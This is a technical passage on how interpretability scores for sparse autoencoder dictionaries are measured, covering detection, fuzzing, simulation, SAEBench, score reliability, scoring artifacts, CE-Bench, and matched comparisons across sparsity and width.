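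Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well 81 explanations fit particular passages, on a scale from "not related" to a full description of the activations. The ratings covered 700 passages, with at least five for each explanation. The rank correlation with the average human rating was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Two methods that need less compute matched the human ratings much less well. Comparing numerical representations of the explanation and the text gave a correlation of 0.32, and measuring whether the explanation makes the text easier to predict gave 0.34. The human scale also has limits, since none of its options penalizes an explanation for fitting text where the latent is inactive.

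All these correlations compare explanations of individual latents, whereas a matched comparison ranks whole dictionaries. Two scoring methods can give high scores to the same latents and still rank dictionaries differently when the dictionaries' average scores differ by a few points. This may be why simulation ranked the TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M differently from detection and fuzzing.

None of the three methods tests what a latent does to the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. The text that activates it has no simple description, and its detection score is only 60%. To test such effects, they strengthened a latent while the model wrote text, then measured how much more probable a scorer found the explanation after reading that text. On average, latents with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test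 than latents with high ones. A dictionary with many latents like the reputation one would score poorly on detection and fuzzing even if people could easily understand what those latents do.

### SAEBench's protocol

SAEBench uses a version of detection with a different mix of examples. Karvonen and colleagues take 1,000 latents that are not dead from each SAE, collect their activations on 2 million tokens of the Pile in contexts of 128 tokens, and use GPT-4o mini as the judge, which both writes the explanations and makes the predictions. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, scored 90 SAEs with SAEBench and describe the procedure in more detail. Every example is a window of 21 tokens, made up of a central token and the ten on each side:

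| Windows | How SAEBench selects them | For explaining | For scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Around the latent's highest activations, without overlap | 10 | 2 |
| Importance-weighted | In proportion to activation, leaving out activations as high as those that define the top windows | 5 | 2 |
| Random | At any position in the text | 0 | 10 |

To write an explanation, the judge receives the 15 windows with brackets around every token whose activation exceeds 1% of the latent's maximum. In the scoring step, it receives its explanation and the other 14 windows, shuffled and without brackets, and lists the ones in which it predicts the latent is active, or answers "None". A window counts as active if any token in it exceeds the same 1% threshold. The latent's score is the share of the 14 windows that the judge classifies correctly, and the SAE's score is the average over latents. Wang and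 colleagues average over 100 latents chosen at random from the 1,000.

Suppose four of a latent's 14 windows are active and ten are not. The judge lists both top windows, one of the importance-weighted windows and one random window. It misses one active window and wrongly lists one inactive window, so it is right about 12 of 14 and the latent scores 86%. Balanced accuracy would be lower, at 82.5%, because it averages the judge's accuracy on active windows (75%) and inactive windows (90%).

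If the judge answers "None", it is right about the ten inactive windows and the latent scores 10/14, or 71%, although the explanation has identified nothing. An average score of 80%, or 11.2 correct windows out of 14, is therefore only 30% of the way from that answer to a perfect score. The SAEBench score also does not distinguish missed active windows from false alarms. A judge could score 80% by finding an average of 1.2 of the four active windows with no false alarms, for a balanced accuracy of 65%, or by finding all four with an average of 2.8 false alarms, for a balanced accuracy of 86%.

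Uninformative explanations can also score below 71%. A judge that lists four windows at random averages 59%, so an uninformative explanation's score depends partly on how many windows it leads the judge to list.

This can change which dictionary looks better, because ten of the 14 windows test precision and only four test recall. Suppose that one dictionary's latents get narrow explanations and another's get broad ones, with these invented results:

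| | Active windows found | Inactive windows rejected | SAEBench score | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow explanations | 50% | 100% | 86% | 75% |
| Broad explanations | 100% | 75% | 82% | 88% |

The dictionary with narrow explanations wins on SAEBench and loses on a balanced set.

The 71% figure also depends on all ten random windows being inactive, which is less likely for latents that are active more often. In an SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 80, the average latent is active on about 0.5% of tokens. If its activations were spread independently through the text, about one of the ten random windows would contain an activation, and answering "None" would score about 64%. With an L0 of 320, more than three of the ten would contain an activation, and "None" would score about 47%. These scores are probably too low for a typical latent, because real activations cluster,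 a few very frequent latents raise the average, and the 1% threshold excludes the weakest activations. But they suggest that SAEBench gives the same uninformative answer a higher score for sparser dictionaries.

### Weak activations and easy negatives

Explanations tend to fit a latent's strongest activations best. Paulo and colleagues compared explanations based only on the strongest examples with explanations based on examples from the whole range. On test sets that covered every tenth of the activation distribution, the median fuzzing score was 73% for explanations from the strongest examples and 77% for those from the whole range. The explanations from the strongest examples were better at rejecting inactive text but recognized fewer of the weaker activations.

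One latent, for example, is most active on the word "buffer". When the explainer was given only the strongest examples, its explanation was about something that separates or protects, and scored 74% on detection. With examples from the whole range, the explanation also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and scored 93%. But wider sampling can hide a pattern. For a latent about food, the strongest examples led to a clear explanation that scored 89%, while a random sample led to a vague one about prepositions and articles that scored 54%.

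Testing only on strongly activating excerpts would miss the first explanation's failure on "buff" and "Buffy", and it can also reverse the ranking of two dictionaries. Suppose that explanations for dictionary A identify 95% of the excerpts in the top tenth of activations, falling steadily to 50% in the bottom tenth. Explanations for dictionary B identify 85% throughout, and both sets of explanations reject 95% of inactive excerpts. If the score is the average of the two rates, A scores 95% and B scores 90% on the top tenth alone, but across the whole range A falls to about 84% while B stays at 90%.

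The thresholds in a JumpReLU SAE remove weak activations that a ReLU SAE would keep. If the weakest activations are the hardest to explain, a test over the whole range of activations should favor the JumpReLU SAE, but a test on strong examples may not show this advantage. SAEBench is closer to the second kind of test, because two of its four chosen active windows come from the latent's highest activations and the other two also favor strong ones.

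The choice of inactive examples also affects the score. Random text seldom contains the word or topic that a latent responds to, so a scorer can easily reject it even with a broad explanation. For example, if a latent is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", an explanation that mentions only "stop" will still do well against random excerpts. Paulo and colleagues suggest taking harder examples from text that activates latents with similar decoder directions. They cite earlier work in which a significant share of explanations did not distinguish between such latents. The problem probably grows with dictionary width, since the latents of a wider dictionary respond to more specific contexts.

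If the interpretability test covers only strong activations, weak activations that nobody could explain can improve a dictionary's reconstruction without lowering its interpretability score. Each weak activation adds less to the reconstruction than a strong one (an activation of 1 adds a vector one-tenth as long as an activation of 10), which is a reason to give it less weight. But weak activations can be numerous, and the reconstruction error depends on all of them.

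## How reliable the scores are

The gap in a matched comparison can be as small as two or three percentage points, so it matters how much a dictionary's score changes when researchers make slightly different choices in the evaluation. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing one part of the pipeline at a time. The scores of individual latents changed a great deal, but dictionary averages were steadier on most tests.

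### Scoring the same latents repeatedly

Most of the experiments used one BatchTopK SAE, with k set to 160, for each of two language models, Pythia-160M and the Swiss multilingual model Apertus-8B. Gemini Flash did all the scoring and, unless the explainer was the part being changed, wrote the explanations. The changes were:

- **Corpus:** the text came from the Pile, from C4 (a collection of web pages), from Wikipedia or from computer code on GitHub.
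- **Draw:** each of five draws took ten passages at random from the 100 that activated the latent most.
- **Explainer:** GPT-4o mini wrote the explanations instead of Gemini Flash.
- **Paraphrase:** Gemini Flash reworded each explanation three times without changing its meaning.

The scores were simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, which measures whether a latent's strongest activations all fit its explanation. For purity, the scorer rates each passage 0, 1 or 2 according to how clearly it expresses the concept in the explanation. The researchers discard the passages rated 1 and rank the rest by the latent's activation. Purity is the average precision of this ranking, which is 1 if every passage that expresses the concept ranks above every passage that does not. For example, if three passages remain and the first and third express the concept, precision is 1 at the first passage and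 2/3 at the third, so purity is their average, 0.83.

To summarize how consistent the scores were, van der Ben and colleagues used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The first variance measures lasting differences between latents, and the second measures how much a latent's score changes between conditions. If lasting differences have a variance of 4 and the changes have a variance of 12, the ICC is 0.25. An ICC of 1 means that every latent keeps its score, and an ICC of 0 means that a latent's score in one condition doesn't help predict its score in another. Estimates can fall slightly below 0 by chance. In the paper, values under 0.5 count as poor and values of at least 0.75 count as good.

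| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus, Pythia | 0.028 | 0.151 | 0.076 | 0.122 |
| Corpus, Apertus | 0.155 | 0.414 | 0.018 | 0.110 |
| Draw, Pythia | −0.021 | 0.178 | 0.349 | −0.010 |
| Draw, Apertus | −0.049 | 0.071 | 0.162 | −0.078 |
| Explainer, Pythia | 0.568 | 0.747 | 0.295 | 0.480 |
| Explainer, Apertus | 0.435 | 0.846 | 0.129 | 0.289 |
| Paraphrase, Pythia | 0.860 | 0.824 | 0.240 | 0.650 |
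| Paraphrase, Apertus | 0.930 | 0.926 | 0.267 | 0.849 |

Except in fuzzing, rewording an explanation made little difference, whereas changing the example passages made a large one. For detection on Pythia, the ICC was 0.151 across corpora and 0.178 across draws, so less than a fifth of the variance came from lasting differences between latents. A researcher who wants to rank individual latents could average several draws. If the noise is independent, the reliability of an average over K draws is

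$$\frac{K \cdot \text{ICC}}{1 + (K-1) \cdot \text{ICC}}$$

Starting from 0.178, five draws would give 0.52, and it would take 14 to reach 0.75.

The small test probably contributes to the noise. Detection used ten active and ten inactive passages per latent, so each verdict counted for 5 percentage points. Within a single draw on Pythia, the standard deviation across latents was only 5 to 6 points, so one changed verdict could move a latent past many others. Paulo and colleagues used 200 excerpts per latent, which should give more reliable scores.

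New draws also produced new explanations, usually similar to the old ones. For one latent in Pythia, the five explanations were nearly identical, yet its simulation score ranged from −0.177 to 0.729 while its detection score stayed at 0.65. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the noise came from the test passages and that checking whether explanations agree cannot reveal it.

Low reliability across corpora may reflect real differences in what a latent responds to in different kinds of text. For example, the explanation for one Pythia latent was about bacterial infections on the Pile and computer viruses on GitHub. But scores were also inconsistent between the Pile and C4, which are both mostly general web text, so these differences cannot explain all of the variation.

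The paper's conclusion that fuzzing is unreliable may not apply to other implementations. Its average fuzzing scores were mostly between 0.51 and 0.57 (guessing gives 0.50), whereas Paulo and colleagues usually found medians around 0.75. When nearly every latent scores close to chance, there are few real differences between latents to detect, so the ICC will be low.

### Why an average can survive noisy latents

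Mean detection scores on Pythia ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688 over the four corpora, and from 0.611 to 0.629 over the five draws. This is compatible with the low ICCs. If a researcher samples n latents at random and scores each of them once, with independent noise, the standard error of the average is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{n}}$$

The standard error depends only on the sum in the numerator, while the ICC measures how that sum divides into its two parts. Two evaluations with the same total spread therefore estimate a dictionary's average equally well, even if one has an ICC of 0.9 and the other 0.1.

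Detection scores for Pythia on the Pile had a standard deviation of 0.086. With that spread, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two dictionaries would be about 2.4 percentage points with 100 latents from each, 1.1 points with 500, and 0.8 points with 1,000. Wang and colleagues scored 100 latents per SAE, and Paulo and colleagues scored about 500 per dictionary in their comparison of SAEs and transcoders. The margins would differ on their scoring scales, but a one-point gap between two dictionaries in a single run is weak evidence at either sample size.

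The formula fails if something shifts the scores of all latents together. This seems to have happened with simulation, whose averages varied greatly between draws:

| Average simulation score | Draw 0 | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.206 | 0.273 | 0.522 | 0.081 | −0.124 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.151 | 0.205 | 0.459 | 0.085 | −0.128 |

Independent noise in about 240 latents would typically move the Pythia average by only about 0.02. The two models also have different latents, yet their averages rise and fall together, so a shared cause is likely, such as a random seed that arranged the test passages the same way for both. Purity follows a similar pattern, with averages from 0.302 to 0.623 on Pythia. Van der Ben and colleagues describe mean scores as stable in most conditions, but this is true only of detection and fuzzing, not of these results.

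A researcher who scored one dictionary on draw 2 and an identical one on draw 4 could get simulation scores that differ by 0.65. Scoring both on the same draw would remove most of that gap, because the shift would affect both averages. Using the same corpus and explainer for both helps for the same reason. Comparisons within one pipeline are therefore much safer than comparisons between scores from different papers, where any of these choices may differ.

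### Pipeline choices compared with SAE designs

Van der Ben and colleagues also scored Matryoshka and standard (ReLU) SAEs, and estimated how much of the variance in scores came from the choice of design and how much from each pipeline choice. These are the percentages for Pythia and Apertus, in that order:

| Source of variance | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 38 / 39 | 60 / 46 | 48 / 29 | 24 / 23 |
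| Draw | 50 / 47 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 8 | 63 / 62 |
| Explainer | 5 / 5 | 11 / 9 | 11 / 6 | 7 / 9 |
| Paraphrase | 4 / 5 | 8 / 13 | 29 / 57 | 7 / 5 |
| SAE design | 2 / 3 | 1 / 15 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |

Together, the pipeline choices account for more of the variance in every score than the design does. (The paper's running text gives a few figures that differ from the table's, such as 59% instead of 50% for the draw's share of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia.) But a design can account for little of the variance and still affect a dictionary's average score. On Pythia, the corpus accounts for 60% of the variance in detection scores and the design for 1%, yet both changed the average by about the same amount. The standard deviation of mean detection was 0.013 across the four corpora and 0.012 across the three designs.

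The large share for the corpus probably reflects changes in the scores of individual latents, which partly cancel in the average. The researchers could follow the same latent from one corpus to another, but not from one SAE to another, because different SAEs have different latents. They could compare designs only through the overall distributions of scores:

| Average score | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
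|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, Pythia | 0.682 | 0.657 | 0.554 | 0.613 |
| Matryoshka, Pythia | 0.602 | 0.678 | 0.546 | 0.622 |
| Standard, Pythia | 0.756 | 0.658 | 0.545 | 0.633 |
| BatchTopK, Apertus | 0.508 | 0.700 | 0.523 | 0.623 |
| Matryoshka, Apertus | 0.675 | 0.619 | 0.525 | 0.575 |
| Standard, Apertus | 0.637 | 0.618 | 0.527 | 0.554 |

No design consistently scores best. On Pythia, the Matryoshka SAE has the highest detection score but the lowest simulation score, while on Apertus it has the highest simulation score. The paper reports differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation of the latents' scores. A d of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. The largest effect on Pythia was −0.44, for the Matryoshka SAE compared with the standard one on simulation. The same pair differed by only −0.10 on purity and 0.01 on fuzzing.

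The paper describes all the effects on Apertus as small, but its averages and standard deviations imply an effect size (d) of about 0.7 for the difference in detection scores between the BatchTopK SAE and either of the other two designs. Even this difference may not come from the design, because the same BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.617 with Gemini Flash in the experiment that compared explainers, almost exactly what the other two designs scored.

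The Apertus SAEs also do not provide a matched comparison. The standard SAE had about 4,100 of its 65,536 latents (6%) active on each token, compared with about 160 in the other two SAEs. Because the standard SAE used about as many latents as the model's activations have dimensions (4,096), its almost perfect reconstruction is expected. Its detection and fuzzing scores were nearly the same as the Matryoshka SAE's, despite a 25-fold difference in L0. The two sets of latents are probably not equally easy to describe, but distinguishing the strongest activations from random text may be too easy a test to show the difference.

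Van der Ben and colleagues limit their conclusions to the settings they tried, which were one scorer and one layer of each model, with 100 to 267 latents per condition. They call the variance shares approximate because they did not test every combination of choices. They studied whether the scores are consistent, but not whether they measure interpretability.

Researchers can run a proposed stability check before interpreting a difference between designs. It repeats the evaluation with several draws and requires an ICC of at least 0.5. The sets of top-scoring latents from different draws must also overlap at least twice as much as they would by chance. Detection on Pythia fails the ICC requirement and only just passes the overlap requirement for the top ten latents. On average, two draws shared fewer than one top-ten latent, which matters to anyone who uses the scores to select latents for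 further study.

A high intraclass correlation (ICC) is neither necessary nor sufficient for a reliable matched comparison. Noisy scores for individual latents can still give a precise average, and a high ICC does not guarantee that the gap between two dictionaries will persist. A more direct test would score both dictionaries on each of several draws and examine the gap. If their averages move by ten points between draws but the gap stays between two and three points, the comparison is sound for that corpus and explainer. Researchers could then repeat the test with another corpus.

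### High scores without reading the explanation

A consistent evaluation can still measure the wrong thing. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found simple rules that predict the answers from the way pipelines construct their test examples, without using the explanation or the meaning of the text.

The main evidence comes from 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia stores for 500 random latents of an SAE on GPT-2 small. The active excerpts are 17 tokens long and centered on the latent's strongest activation, which falls on the middle token in 91.3% of them. Fuzzing marks the tokens that activate the latent, so the middle token almost always has a mark in active excerpts, but it almost never has one in inactive excerpts. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token has a mark reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that did the scoring averaged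 0.838.

The stored runs do not record which tokens had marks, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version Neuronpedia had used. If the marks in inactive excerpts were instead in random positions, the rule would score 0.880. A second rule, which uses only the number of marks, avoids this uncertainty and scores 0.969. Active excerpts had an average of 1.9 marks and inactive ones 3.6, because the code marks only the stronger activations in active excerpts but also counts the weak ones when setting the number of marks in inactive excerpts.

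Changing the excerpts can remove one clue and leave the other. Newer runs for Gemma-2-2B use 127-token excerpts in which the strongest activation can be anywhere. The middle-token rule's score falls to 0.552 on these, but the mark-counting rule scores 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models. EleutherAI's current pipeline, delphi, also leaves excerpts uncentered by default. But it always marks the same position in inactive excerpts and seldom marks that position in active ones, so a rule based on that position scores 0.978. Chen found a separate problem in delphi's sampling, which also used 10 of each latent's 50 active test excerpts to write the explanation.

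How well a rule based on marks can do depends on how differently the two kinds of excerpt are marked:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-)\big)$$

Here P₊ and P₋ are the distributions of marks in active and inactive excerpts, and TV is the total variation distance between them, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the distributions are identical, no such rule can beat 50% on average. A pipeline could make the distributions identical by giving each inactive excerpt the marks of a randomly chosen active excerpt of the same length. Chen proposed this but did not build or test it.

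Detection avoids these clues because its excerpts have no marks. SAEBench centers most of its active windows on the peak, as Neuronpedia does, but shows them to the judge unmarked, so the judge has to read the text to decide whether the middle token fits the explanation. The detection result is therefore a useful check on the fuzzing result when a comparison reports both.

Simulation has a position clue of its own. On Neuronpedia's excerpts, predicting activity on the middle token and nowhere else gives an average correlation of 0.732. It also has a sequence clue, because OpenAI's test sets for neurons combine passages that activate a neuron strongly with random ones. The published files list the five strongest passages first. On 400 neurons in GPT-2 XL, predicting equal activity on every token of those five passages scores 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 never saw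 the order of the passages, so it could not have used this clue. But the result shows how much a simulator can gain just by recognizing which passages are active, which becomes clear when we divide the correlation into two parts:

$$r = \sqrt{(1-u)(1-v)}\; r_{\text{within}} + \sqrt{uv}\; r_{\text{between}}$$

Here r_within is the correlation within passages, and r_between is the correlation between passage averages. u is the share of the variance in real activations that lies between passages, and v is the same share for the predictions. A simulator that predicts a single value for each passage has v = 1, so the within-passage term is zero and its score can be at most √u. On these neurons √u averaged 0.288. A simulator that knew only each passage's average activation would therefore score higher than GPT-4, even though it couldn't tell which tokens activate the neuron.

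### Do the clues change the rankings?

Language models do not necessarily use a clue that is available to them. In the GPT-2 fuzzing runs, Chen looked at the few excerpts where the middle-token rule gives the wrong answer. Each of three language models accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 active excerpts whose middle token was unmarked, and rejected all five inactive excerpts whose middle token was marked. The models do not appear to have followed the rule, although 16 excerpts per model is a small sample. It is harder to rule out that they used the number of marks, because their accuracy was somewhat higher on latents where counting marks worked well. That could also happen if latents that respond to something specific are easier to classify, both for the models and by counting marks.

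Chen then tested whether the position clue changes how latents rank in simulation. Chen used Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text, and compared its scores on Neuronpedia's excerpts with its scores on 64-token passages of web text, in which the peak could fall anywhere. The average for 49 latents fell from 0.478 on the excerpts to 0.331 on the web text. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.732, higher than the 0.512 between the scores on the excerpts and those of the middle-token rule. By criteria set in advance, the test did not show that the clue had reordered the latents.

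The test could have missed a smaller effect. When Chen ran it on artificial scores, it first detected a reordering when the position clue had a weight of 0.6. The drop in the average is hard to interpret because the two sets differ in passage length and proportion of inactive text. But Jev was clearly using the explanations. On the web passages, it scored 0.013 when each latent was given another latent's explanation, and the best rule based on position alone scored 0.015.

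None of these tests compared dictionaries, and the mark count might be a stronger clue for some dictionaries than for others. In Neuronpedia's runs, the difference in marks comes from weak activations, which a ReLU SAE has more of than a JumpReLU SAE. If scorers use the count, the ReLU SAE could get higher fuzzing scores for a reason unrelated to its explanations. Researchers could check this by scoring both dictionaries with shuffled explanations and with the mark-counting rule.

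### Intruder detection

Some of these problems arise because the score depends on a written explanation. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) argues that such scores make it hard to separate the explanation's quality from the latent's interpretability. A latent with a clear pattern can score low because the explainer is weak. The paper adapts existing methods to score SAEs and transcoders without written explanations.

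In intruder detection, a judge sees several passages that activate a latent and one, the intruder, that does not, and has to pick the intruder. The latent's score is the share of trials in which the judge is right. With four activating passages and one intruder, random guessing gives an average score of 20%. If the activating passages share a pattern that the judge can recognize, the intruder should stand out, even if the pattern is hard to put into words.

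People can do the same task as a language model, so researchers can compare their answers. Paulo and Belrose compared their scores with human evaluations on similar tasks and in several setups. Agreement would show that the language model can reasonably replace a human judge on this task, but not that either could say what the latent responds to, which a researcher usually needs to know to use the latent.

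The choice of intruder affects how hard the test is, just as the choice of inactive excerpts affects detection. A random passage is easy to spot because the judge only has to notice that it lacks the word or topic the others share.

A latent with two unrelated meanings can also pass some trials. Suppose half of its activations are on Korean text and half on academic citations. Four randomly chosen passages will all be of one kind in one trial out of eight, and the judge will then see a clear pattern. If the researchers use only the strongest activations and those are all on Korean text, this will happen in every trial. Intruder detection removes the noise from explainers and wording, but the score still depends on which passages the researchers draw. Van der Ben and colleagues found that this was one of the largest sources of noise in their experiments.

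### CE-Bench

*CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) also removes the judge. It uses 5,000 pairs of stories written by GPT-4.1 about 1,000 familiar subjects. The two stories in each pair describe the same subject in sharply different ways. Because the stories are fixed, the same SAE should get the same score each time, without further calls to an outside language model.

For each pair, the benchmark averages every latent's activation over the tokens of each story, which gives two vectors, V₁ and V₂. It then calculates two scores:

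$$\text{contrast} = \max |V_1 - V_2|, \qquad \text{independence} = \max |(V_1 + V_2) - I_{\text{avg}}|$$

The vector I_avg is the average of V₁ + V₂ over all pairs, and the benchmark rescales the differences before it takes each maximum. If one story presents a dog as a loyal pet and the other as a dangerous stray, a latent for danger should produce high contrast. A latent that responds to dogs should produce high independence, because most of the other stories are about something else. The final score adds contrast and independence, then subtracts a penalty that appears to depend on the share of latents that are active.

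Gulko and colleagues compared CE-Bench's scores with SAEBench's interpretability scores for 48 SAEs. Adding the penalty increased the share of SAE pairs that the two benchmarks ranked in the same order from 70% to 77%, and increased their rank correlation from 0.55 to 0.71. But the researchers chose the penalty's weight, 0.25, because it gave the best agreement with SAEBench, so the correlation would probably be lower than 0.71 on new SAEs. Agreement with SAEBench also cannot show that CE-Bench avoids SAEBench's weaknesses, and it is not evidence that CE-Bench's scores agree with human judgments.

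A more basic problem is that the contrast for a pair of stories is a maximum, so it depends only on the latent that differs most between them. A dictionary with a few clear latents and thousands of incomprehensible ones could score well. A wider dictionary is also more likely to contain a latent with a large difference, which may partly explain why CE-Bench scores rise with width.

The penalty makes the final score hard to use in a matched comparison. Dictionaries with more active latents usually reconstruct activations better, and the penalty lowers their scores even if their latents are just as easy to understand. Some of the tradeoff between interpretability and reconstruction would come from the scoring formula. A matched comparison should use the sum of contrast and independence without the penalty, although that sum agreed less with SAEBench than the final score did.

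## Matching two designs, and the effects of sparsity and width

A dictionary's interpretability score depends on its sparsity and width as well as its design. If researchers train only one dictionary of each design, they cannot tell which of these caused a difference in scores. They need to train several of each design and decide what to hold equal when comparing them.

### The procedure

A matched comparison has four steps:

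1. **Train.** The researchers train each design at several L0 values, with the same width, training data and location in the model.
2. **Plot.** They score every dictionary with the same pipeline and plot its score against its reconstruction quality. If one dictionary is worse on both axes than another of the same design, it is not on that design's frontier.
3. **Interpolate.** Dictionaries of two designs rarely have exactly the same reconstruction quality, so the researchers join neighboring points of each design with a line and read off both scores at a shared level.
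4. **Check for dominance.** They repeat this at every level that both designs cover. One design dominates the other over that range if it scores higher throughout.

Here are invented results for two designs, A and B:

| L0 | Loss increase, A | Score, A | Loss increase, B | Score, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| 128 | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.72 |

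A scores higher at every L0, but it also does more damage to the model's predictions. To compare the designs at equal damage, take the B dictionary with a loss increase of 0.08, which scores 0.77. No A dictionary has that loss increase, so we interpolate between the two nearest:

$$0.73 + \frac{0.08 - 0.07}{0.12 - 0.07} \times (0.78 - 0.73) = 0.74$$

B therefore leads by 3 percentage points. Both designs cover loss increases from 0.07 to 0.13, and B leads by 1.4 to 3 points throughout that range. The order reverses because B needs fewer active latents to reach the same reconstruction quality. It reaches a loss increase of 0.08 with 64 active latents, while A would need about 115.

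The result depends slightly on how we interpolate: using a logarithmic scale for loss increase changes A's score at 0.08 from 0.74 to 0.742. A bigger concern is that B's smallest lead, 1.4 points, is only just above the 1.1-point margin of error for 500 latents per dictionary, calculated earlier from van der Ben and colleagues' data. The researchers could train another A dictionary with an L0 near 115 to measure the score instead of interpolating it.

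Outside the overlap, one of the two scores would be a guess that depends on how we extend the curve. If we extend B's line to a loss increase of 0.20, B scores 0.84, above A's 0.82. But A's curve flattens, gaining 1 point per 0.01 nats at first and only half a point after 0.12. If B's curve flattened to 0.2 points per 0.01 nats, B would score 0.81 and the frontiers would cross. Extending A's line to a loss increase of 0.05 is also unreliable, because A may be unable to reach that value at that width.

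### L0, reconstruction or description length

Researchers can match dictionaries on different quantities, and each answers a different question:

| Match on | Question |
|---|---|
| L0 | With the same number of active latents per token, which design scores higher or reconstructs better? |
| Reconstruction | Among dictionaries that are equally faithful to the model, which has latents that are easier to describe? |
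| Description length | With the same number of bits to describe each activation, which design scores higher or reconstructs better? |

Matching on L0 is common. Karvonen and colleagues note that most work on new SAE designs mainly tests whether reconstruction improves at a given sparsity. Matching on L0 also makes sense for someone who has to read every active latent on a token, since 64 latents take twice as long to read as 32. But in the invented example, neither design wins overall at matched L0, because A has higher scores and B has better reconstruction.

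Description length takes both sparsity and width into account. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a code for sending activations to someone who has the decoder. For each token, the sender lists the active latents and their activations. With b bits for each activation and a dictionary of m latents, the length is at most about

$$\text{DL} \lesssim L_0\,(b + \log_2 m)$$

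because it takes log₂ m bits to specify one latent out of m. The formula ignores the cost of sending the decoder, which is small when spread over a large dataset.

For example, at 7 bits per activation, an SAE for GPT-2 with an L0 of 65 and 25,000 latents needs 1,405 bits per token, while sending the 768 entries of the activation vector directly would take 5,376 bits. A lookup table with one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens is the other extreme. Ayonrinde and colleagues give its code length as 13,993 bits, but their formula gives about 2,006 (13,993 comes from multiplying the formula's two bracketed terms instead of adding them). The SAE still has the shortest code, although it captures only 93% of the variance and the other two codes are lossless.

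A sparser dictionary can have a longer description if it has more latents. Suppose two dictionaries reconstruct equally well, one with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 64, and the other with 1,048,576 latents and an L0 of 60. Identifying each active latent takes 15 bits in the first and 20 bits in the second. With another 7 bits for each activation, the first needs 64 × 22 = 1,408 bits and the second needs 60 × 27 = 1,620.

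Ayonrinde and colleagues set a maximum loss and train SAEs of various widths and sparsities that stay within it. They round each SAE's activations as coarsely as that limit allows, then choose the SAE whose rounded activations need the fewest bits. They tried this on images of handwritten digits. Among BatchTopK SAEs with the same error, the one that needed the fewest bits had latents for pen strokes that several digits share. Wider and sparser SAEs had latents that resembled whole digits, while narrower and denser ones had latents for small fragments.

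This suggests that short descriptions go with useful latents, but the evidence comes from one small image dataset. A short code also need not be readable, so Ayonrinde and colleagues require that people can understand each latent on its own. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) points out that the method cannot be used to choose an L0 at a fixed width, because changing L0 changes reconstruction, and description lengths are comparable only between SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction.

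### How sparsity affects the scores

For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues trained seven SAE designs at three widths, with target L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. Lower L0 often improved interpretability scores, but higher L0 improved reconstruction and reduced absorption, in which a specific latent keeps a general one inactive, as in the earlier "Elephant" example. They suggest an L0 between 50 and 150 as a reasonable compromise.

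SAEBench recommends training a new design at several L0 values from 20 to 200, alongside comparable baselines. Many of its measures correlate strongly with sparsity, so one design can seem better than another only because its dictionaries are sparser or denser. Penalty-based designs may miss their target L0, which can cause such a difference in sparsity by accident.

Matching on L0 and matching on reconstruction are most likely to give different results at low L0. Below an L0 of 100, the designs in SAEBench differ clearly in loss recovered. From 100 to 500, most are about equal, so matching on L0 roughly matches reconstruction too. However, designs with similar loss recovered can still have large differences in loss increase, so researchers should check the loss increase before treating the two matching methods as equivalent.

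Some of the relationship between sparsity and interpretability may come from SAEBench's scoring, which gives an uninformative answer a higher score when latents are active less often.

### When L0 is too low

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct range. They argue that an SAE below this range learns the wrong latents, because with too few active latents it can reduce its error by combining features that tend to occur together. Researchers often treat L0 as a free choice, as long as it is not so high that the latents become dense.

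Suppose, for example, that a model represents "beach" and "holiday" as perpendicular directions of length one, and "holiday" is present on 60% of the tokens where "beach" is. If the SAE can use only one latent on these tokens, a pure "beach" latent misses "holiday" 60% of the time, for an average squared error of 0.6. If the latent also includes a fraction c of the "holiday" direction, the error is

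$$0.6\,(1-c)^2 + 0.4\,c^2$$

This has a minimum of 0.24 at c = 0.6. Training on reconstruction therefore favors the mixed latent, although the model represents the two concepts separately.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on artificial activations for which they knew the true features. In the smallest test, five features were each present 40% of the time, so an average of two were active at once. They started an SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution. One feature was positively correlated with the other four, and the latents for those four each gained a component of it. When they made the correlations negative, the latents instead gained a negative component, which may not correspond to any concept.

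A larger test had 50 features and a true L0 of 11. With L0 set to 5, a trained SAE had an MSE of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features had an MSE of 4.88. A researcher choosing between them by reconstruction at equal L0 would reject the correct dictionary. Setting L0 to 18 was also harmful, but the SAE still learned many correct latents, whereas setting it to 5 affected every latent.
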